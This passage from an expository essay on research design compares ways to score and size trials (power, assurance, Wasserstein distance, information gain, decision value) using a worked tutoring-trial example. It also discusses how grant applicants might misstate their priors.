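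Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose researchers hold N(0.2, 0.1) although the true effects of such programmes vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. They expect a root-mean-square shift of 0.046 from the 50-pupil trial. The actual shift is 0.058 because the results vary more than they expect, but this is still well below the 0.153 for people with the right amount of uncertainty. A funder who ranked studies by expected learning would therefore pass over fields whose members are too sure of themselves, though these may be the fields that most need new data. Forecasters' confidence is an unreliable guide to their accuracy, so the funder should probably widen a consensus prior based on experts' stated certainty.

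Helin and colleagues prove a bound that offers some reassurance about small errors in the prior. It applies to the version of the score that averages distances without squaring them. If the sampling error is normal and not too small, and the priors have thin tails, the error in expected learning is at most a constant times the W2 distance between the wrong prior and the right one. The constant depends on the model, and they prove only a weaker result for squared W2. In the tutoring trial, setting the prior's standard deviation at 0.22 instead of 0.20 raises the 50-pupil score from 0.153 to 0.178, so a 10% error in the standard deviation produces a 16% error in the score.

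Arena, Waldorp and Marsman (2026), in *What is your Prior Worth?*, tested the effect of wrong priors on models of networks, such as those of psychological symptoms. Each link in these networks represents the correlation between two variables after allowing for all the others. Arena and colleagues' planner takes a prior from an earlier study and chooses a sample large enough for strong evidence about a link of typical strength. They randomly added or removed each link that the earlier study had left uncertain, then planned the new study again.

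Understating the strength of the link led to a larger sample than necessary, and overstating it led to one that was too small. With ten variables, even slight errors had these effects. Because the effect on sample size was predictable, a planner who is unsure can assume a weaker link and accept a larger sample. The simulations covered only random errors in the pattern of links, and a systematic bias in the earlier study might distort the plan more.

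A planner can estimate the prior from the results of similar studies instead of asking experts. *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (2026) does this by fitting a distribution to the true effects behind a collection of earlier estimates, then choosing the design that does best under that distribution. It shows that the prior generally affects the choice of design when a study has several unknowns, but not when it has only one. That fits the normal model of the tutoring trial, where a larger trial is better under every prior, although the prior still determines how much better and so whether the extra pupils are worth their cost. Biases in the literature also bias the fitted prior. For example, if journals have published mainly the studies with large estimates, the prior will be too optimistic unless the planner corrects for this.

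### Priors in grant applications

Grant applicants have reasons to distort their priors, and the direction depends on how the funder judges proposals. If the funder requires a certain level of statistical power, an applicant with a small budget gains by overstating the expected effect, because 175 pupils per arm then looks like enough. If the funder favors studies with high expected learning, the same applicant gains by claiming that researchers in the field know little or are badly wrong.

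A researcher can raise her study's score by exaggerating her disagreement with the consensus. If the pioneer believes N(0, 3) but tells the funder she believes N(−3, 3), her study's score rises from 2.20 to 3.40 when the consensus prior is updated, and from 4.14 to 6.64 when her own prior is updated. Almost all of the 6.64 would be there with no data. Subtracting the no-data score removes the reward for a false mean but not for a false standard deviation. If she claims N(0, 6), the square root of the remainder rises from 2.03 to 3.17.

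Mikhaeil and Green suggest rewarding honest answers, and a funder could in principle do this with the logarithmic penalty. If the funder scores the pioneer on the probability density she gave to the estimate her study eventually reports, claiming N(−3, 3) raises her expected penalty by 0.45 nats. But this deters her only if the added penalty matters more to her than the better chance of a grant, and the funder can't score a rejected proposal, because that study never produces an estimate.

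A funder can avoid much of the problem by taking the consensus prior from people who have no stake in the decision. In the project description for *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) note that forecasts collected in advance can later be compared with the results to gauge a study's contribution. The same forecasts could serve as the prior when the proposal is judged. The pioneer's prior is harder to replace because it is her private opinion. The funder could ask her to forecast several studies by other teams that are about to report, and set w according to how accurate she is. This takes time and tests her judgement on questions other than her own, but she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

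## One trial sized by each rule

The table applies each rule to the tutoring trial with its usual prior, N(0.2, 0.2), at five sizes. One of them is the 393 pupils per arm that the standard power formula gives.

| Score | 50 per arm | 100 | 200 | 393 | 800 | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power if the effect is 0.2 | 17% | 29% | 52% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Assurance | 25% | 38% | 51% | 61% | 69% | 84% |
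| Prior variance removed | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| Root-mean-square W2, in prior standard deviations | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Expected information gain, in nats | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 1.42 | no limit |
| Value for a decision | 30% | 52% | 71% | 84% | 91% | 100% |

The last row is for a district with a threshold of zero, which will buy tutoring unless it concludes that tutoring does harm. It would buy without a trial, so a trial helps only if it reveals harm. The row gives the trial's value as a percentage of the value of knowing the true effect.

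### Same order, different amounts

Every score rises with the number of pupils. With one normal prior and known noise, the W2, information and precision scores rank any set of designs for measuring this effect in the same order, because all three rise as the posterior standard deviation falls.

Suppose the researchers can afford either 200 pupils per arm with the ordinary test or 150 with a more accurate one, which reduces the standard deviation of pupils' scores from 1 to 0.8 without changing the effect. The posterior standard deviation would be 0.089 with the first design and 0.084 with the second, so the second is better by all three scores. It also has more power and a higher value for the district's decision. When choosing between two studies of one effect at the same cost, a planner doesn't need to settle which score is right.

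The scores do differ in how quickly the gains from adding pupils diminish. Enlarging the trial from 393 to 800 pupils per arm adds 94% as much information as the first 50 per arm did, but only 32% as much squared W2, 26% as much decision value and 11% as much reduction in variance.

The gain from each extra pupil shrinks at a different rate under each measure. Let k = 1 + n/50, where n is the number of pupils per arm and 50 is the number per arm that the prior is worth. After n pupils per arm, the next pupil adds 1/k as much information as the first did, 1/k^1.5 as much squared W2 and 1/k² as much reduction in variance. At 393 pupils per arm, these fractions are 11%, 3.8% and 1.3%.

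*Testing for Underpowered Literatures* estimates that doubling the sample of every randomised trial in 25 leading economics journals would have raised the share of significant results by only 7.2 percentage points, compared with 17.8 points if every trial had 80% power for its true effect. The paper concludes that power calculations work surprisingly well, and that funders who want more power should consider better measurement as well as larger samples. But doubling would also add little if most of the treatments had almost no effect, so the low figure is weak evidence that researchers chose their sample sizes well.

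### Where to stop

The researchers can't use any of these scores to decide when to stop recruiting, because each one keeps rising as they recruit more participants. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* describes the same problem with statistical power.

In that 2022 paper, the plan with the highest expected reward uses the whole sample budget, even though the last participants add almost no power. Subtracting a small penalty for each participant gives a single best sample size, which doesn't depend much on the exact penalty.

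The cost per participant matters more for learning scores. Suppose three funders judge trials by different scores: variance removed, squared W2 and information. Each values learning at a rate that makes 200 pupils per arm the best size. If the cost per pupil then halves, the best size rises to 304 per arm for the funder using variance removed, 347 for the one using squared W2 and 450 for the one using information.

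Planners who use power avoid the problem by stopping at a conventional 80%. A fixed target is easier to apply than weighing costs against benefits. Kunzmann and colleagues say that there are economic reasons to do that weighing, but that trialists often find benefits hard to quantify and also have to satisfy ethical standards and regulators' guidelines.

Bacchetti (2010), in *Current sample size conventions*, objects to treating 80% power as a threshold. He argues that a trial with slightly less power is only slightly less valuable, and that planners can't accurately determine what sample size gives 80% power anyway. He cites a study of trials in four leading medical journals in which errors in the assumed standard deviation put the sample size off by a factor of more than two in over half the trials, and more than five in about a quarter.

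Bacchetti suggests that planners could instead maximize a study's projected value divided by its total cost, which avoids having to put a price on learning. Suppose the tutoring trial costs £20,000 to set up and £100 per pupil. The best ratio then comes at these sizes:

| Score | Pupils per arm with the best ratio of score to cost |
|---|---|
| Variance removed | 71 |
| Squared W2 | 91 |
| Value for the district's decision | about 115 |
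| Information | about 130 |
| Power if the effect is 0.2 | about 245 |

All of these are well below 393. Even the size with the most power per pound has only 60% power.

Bacchetti also offers a shortcut that uses only costs, which is to choose the sample size that minimizes total cost divided by the square root of the sample size. Here that gives 100 pupils per arm, where recruitment costs as much as setup. He recommends this mainly for new questions that people know very little about.

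A good ratio is the right aim only if the funder can spend the savings on other studies that are about as promising. A district with one question and no other use for the money should keep recruiting until adding another pupil is no longer worth £100.

### When a small trial is worth very little

Halving the tutoring trial from 50 pupils per arm to 25 reduces its value for the district's decision by more than half, from 30% of the maximum to 12%. This contradicts Bacchetti's argument that each added participant always adds less value than the one before, so that halving a sample keeps more than half the value. The argument does hold for the trial's variance, squared W2 and information scores.

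As with the oil company's seismic survey, a small study can be worth disproportionately little. Whitmeyer (2024) traces this observation to 1984 work by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. Results that move beliefs only slightly won't change a clear preference, and a small tutoring trial rarely moves the mean below zero.

Whitmeyer also shows that the problem disappears if the planner can choose the most useful form for a given amount of information. The proof relies on mixing studies. For example, a funder could draw lots to give one question in ten a large trial and the others none. On average, each question would get a tenth of a large trial's information and a tenth of its value. Ten tiny trials might provide as much information in total without changing any decisions.

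### One large trial or eight small ones

Suppose a funder can pay for 800 pupils and has eight teaching programmes to consider. The prior for each is N(0.2, 0.2), and learning about one gives no information about the others. The funder could test one programme with 400 pupils per arm or all eight with 50 per arm. Squared W2, information and variance all add across independent questions, so the two designs' totals are easy to compare.

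| Score | One trial, 400 per arm | Eight trials, 50 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected squared W2, in prior variances | 1.33 | 4.69 |
| Total expected information gain, in nats | 1.10 | 2.77 |
| Total variance removed, in prior variances | 0.89 | 4.00 |
| Total decision value, compared with knowing one effect exactly | 0.84 | 2.41 |
| Power of each trial if the effect is 0.2 | 81% | 17% |
| Expected number of significant benefits | 0.61 | 1.99 |
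| Chance of at least one false benefit if no programme works | 2.5% | 18% |

The eight small trials produce 3.5 times as much expected learning as the large trial when measured by squared W2, and 2.5 times as much when measured by information. A grant committee that insisted on 80% power would reject all eight. Yet if every programme has an effect of 0.2, there is a 77% chance that at least one of the eight trials gives a significant result, almost the same as for the large trial.

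Bacchetti's argument about opportunity costs supports the small trials. Each pupil added to a large trial contributes less than the one before, and could have contributed more to a smaller trial. He accepts that concentrating resources makes sense when one study is much more promising than the rest. In this example, putting all 800 pupils into one question beats the equal split only if that question matters at least 5.5 times as much as each of the others when learning is measured by squared W2, 3.2 times when it is measured by information, and 9 times when it is measured by variance removed.

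The case for the large trial rests partly on how readers will use the results. Its 95% posterior interval extends 0.13 either side of the mean, compared with 0.28 for each small trial, so it answers its one question much more precisely. Selective publication would also distort the small trials more. If journals published only significant benefits, the small trials' published estimates would average 0.56, compared with an average true effect of 0.38. For the large trial, the figures would be 0.33 and 0.32.

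Set-up costs are another reason to run fewer trials. At £20,000 per trial and £100 per pupil, the large trial costs £100,000 and the eight small ones cost £240,000. With £100,000 to spend, the funder would get the most squared W2 from three trials with about 67 pupils per arm, and the most information from two trials with 150 pupils per arm.

A funder who gives up the 80% standard may still need a minimum sample size. *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* (2019) models scientists who choose whatever sample size pays best. Most of their studies end up either very small or well powered. Without a minimum, some applicants might propose trials with far fewer than 50 pupils per arm.

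### How thinly to spread the money

If the funder had twenty programmes to consider instead of eight, the same 800 pupils would allow 20 per arm in each trial. The expected total squared W2 would rise from 4.69 to 6.19, and information from 2.77 to 3.36 nats. The total decision value would fall from 2.41 to 1.53, because trials that small would seldom change a decision.

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for this choice. The planner first finds the trial size with the highest decision value per participant. If there are enough participants to give every idea a trial of at least that size, the planner splits them equally among all the ideas. Otherwise, the planner tests only as many ideas as that size allows. For districts with a threshold of zero, the best size is about 52 pupils per arm, so the funder should test about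 eight programmes, however many are waiting.

The best size depends on how far the prior mean is from the threshold. If the programmes were expensive enough that districts needed a gain of 0.6 to buy them, the single large trial would be worth about 1.5 times as much as the eight small ones. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* similarly finds that people choosing the best of many options that look identical at first often do better by ignoring some than by measuring all of them equally.

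Sudijono and colleagues applied their method to Netflix, whose product changes typically have effects centred near zero. The company's power calculations led to tests with several million users each. With 250 million users available and no cost per test, they found that Netflix should run far more tests, with far fewer users in each. A fixed cost per test reduced the best number of tests, but it was still several times the current number in every case they tried.

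That advice suits a company that can generate new ideas cheaply and adopt any that seem likely to help. It is less suited to research on schools, where each trial is expensive to set up and a mistaken finding may influence many districts.

### When the rankings diverge

W2, information and precision no longer always rank designs the same way when a study measures several things. Suppose a trial measures tutoring's effects on reading and mathematics, and that beliefs about the two effects are independent, with equally wide priors. Let r be the posterior standard deviation of an effect divided by its prior standard deviation. Under the information rule, the best design has the smallest sum of ln r across the two effects. Under total variance it has the smallest sum of r², and under the squared W2 formula of Helin and colleagues, the smallest sum of r.

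For example, one design might leave ratios of 0.2 for reading and 0.9 for mathematics, while another leaves 0.5 and 0.6. The first is better by information and the second by total variance. They tie on squared W2, because both pairs add up to 1.1.

A decision can give even more reason to focus on one of the effects. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) considers trials that recruit several types of participant to inform a decision about expanding a programme. It proves that, under certain conditions, a small enough budget should be spent entirely on one type.

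Suppose the tutoring trial is for a district with 60% of its pupils in primary school and 40% in secondary school, and the district will buy tutoring for everyone or for no one. Suppose also that beliefs about the effects in the two groups are independent, each with the prior N(0, 0.2). If the trial has 25 or fewer pupils per arm, it should recruit only primary pupils. A planner who wanted to maximize squared W2 or information about the two effects would recruit equal numbers of primary and secondary pupils.

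Power can also lead to a different division of participants. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (Yang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) proposes a rule to prevent any of a company's experiments from being badly underpowered. The rule gives each experiment participants in proportion to the square of the ratio of its noise to the effect it needs to detect.

Suppose two tutoring programmes have the same prior and noise, but the smallest effect of interest is 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second. If their trials share 400 pupils per arm, Yang and colleagues' rule assigns 320 per arm to the first and 80 to the second, which gives both trials 72% power. A planner maximizing squared W2 or information would assign 200 per arm to each, which gives 52% and 98% power. Yang and colleagues recommend their rule for initial screening, when missing a good idea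 is the main danger, and prefer precision once a company needs to know how large an effect is.

Rankings can also differ when a funder compares studies of different questions. Suppose a tutoring trial with 50 pupils per arm costs the same as a trial of text-message reminders with 800 pupils per arm. The prior for reminders is N(0.2, 0.1), so people are already 98% sure that reminders help.

| Score | Tutoring trial | Reminder trial |
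|---|---|---|
| Expected squared W2 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Expected information gain, in nats | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Power if the effect is 0.2 | 17% | 98% |
| Decision value with a threshold of zero | 0.0050 | 0.0004 |

A funder who went by information or power would choose the reminder trial, which would precisely answer a question that is already nearly settled. The tutoring trial is the better choice by squared W2 or decision value.

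*Prioritizing covariates in the planning of future studies in the meta-analytic framework* (Karvanen and Sillanpää, 2016) compares seven criteria for choosing which genes or other factors to study next. One is the expected fall in a p-value calculated against the smallest important effect. Researchers using it would stop studying any gene whose current estimate is below that effect, even if the estimate came from a tiny sample. Those using expected information would give such a gene high priority because they know so little about it.

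If the prior isn't normal, expected information gain and expected squared W2 can rank studies differently even for a single effect. Suppose a new programme has a 10% chance of being a breakthrough with an effect of 1, and is otherwise equally likely to have an effect of 0 or 0.1. One study would show only whether the programme is a breakthrough, and another would show only whether it has any effect. The second has the higher expected information gain (0.69 nats against 0.33), but the first has the higher expected squared W2 (0.15 against 0.09), because finding a breakthrough would move beliefs a long way.

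The chance of extreme effects also matters when a company divides participants among experiments. Sudijono and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if very large effects are common enough, the company should divide participants equally among all its ideas. If such effects are rare and participants are few, it can do better by putting everyone into one test. Sudijono and colleagues found that spreading participants out was still better under many normal priors, so thin tails alone don't justify a single large test.

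Finally, expected KL divergence and expected squared W2 can rank trials differently when a funder forecasts the data with one prior and updates another. Suppose a research community holds the prior N(0.2, 0.1) for another programme, and an applicant who holds N(−0.2, 0.2) proposes a trial with 50 pupils per arm. If the funder uses the applicant's forecast but updates the community's prior, the expected KL divergence is 0.49 nats, higher than the tutoring trial's 0.35. But expected squared W2 is only 0.010, lower than the tutoring trial's 0.023, because the community's prior is so narrow that a trial of this size would move its mean only slightly.
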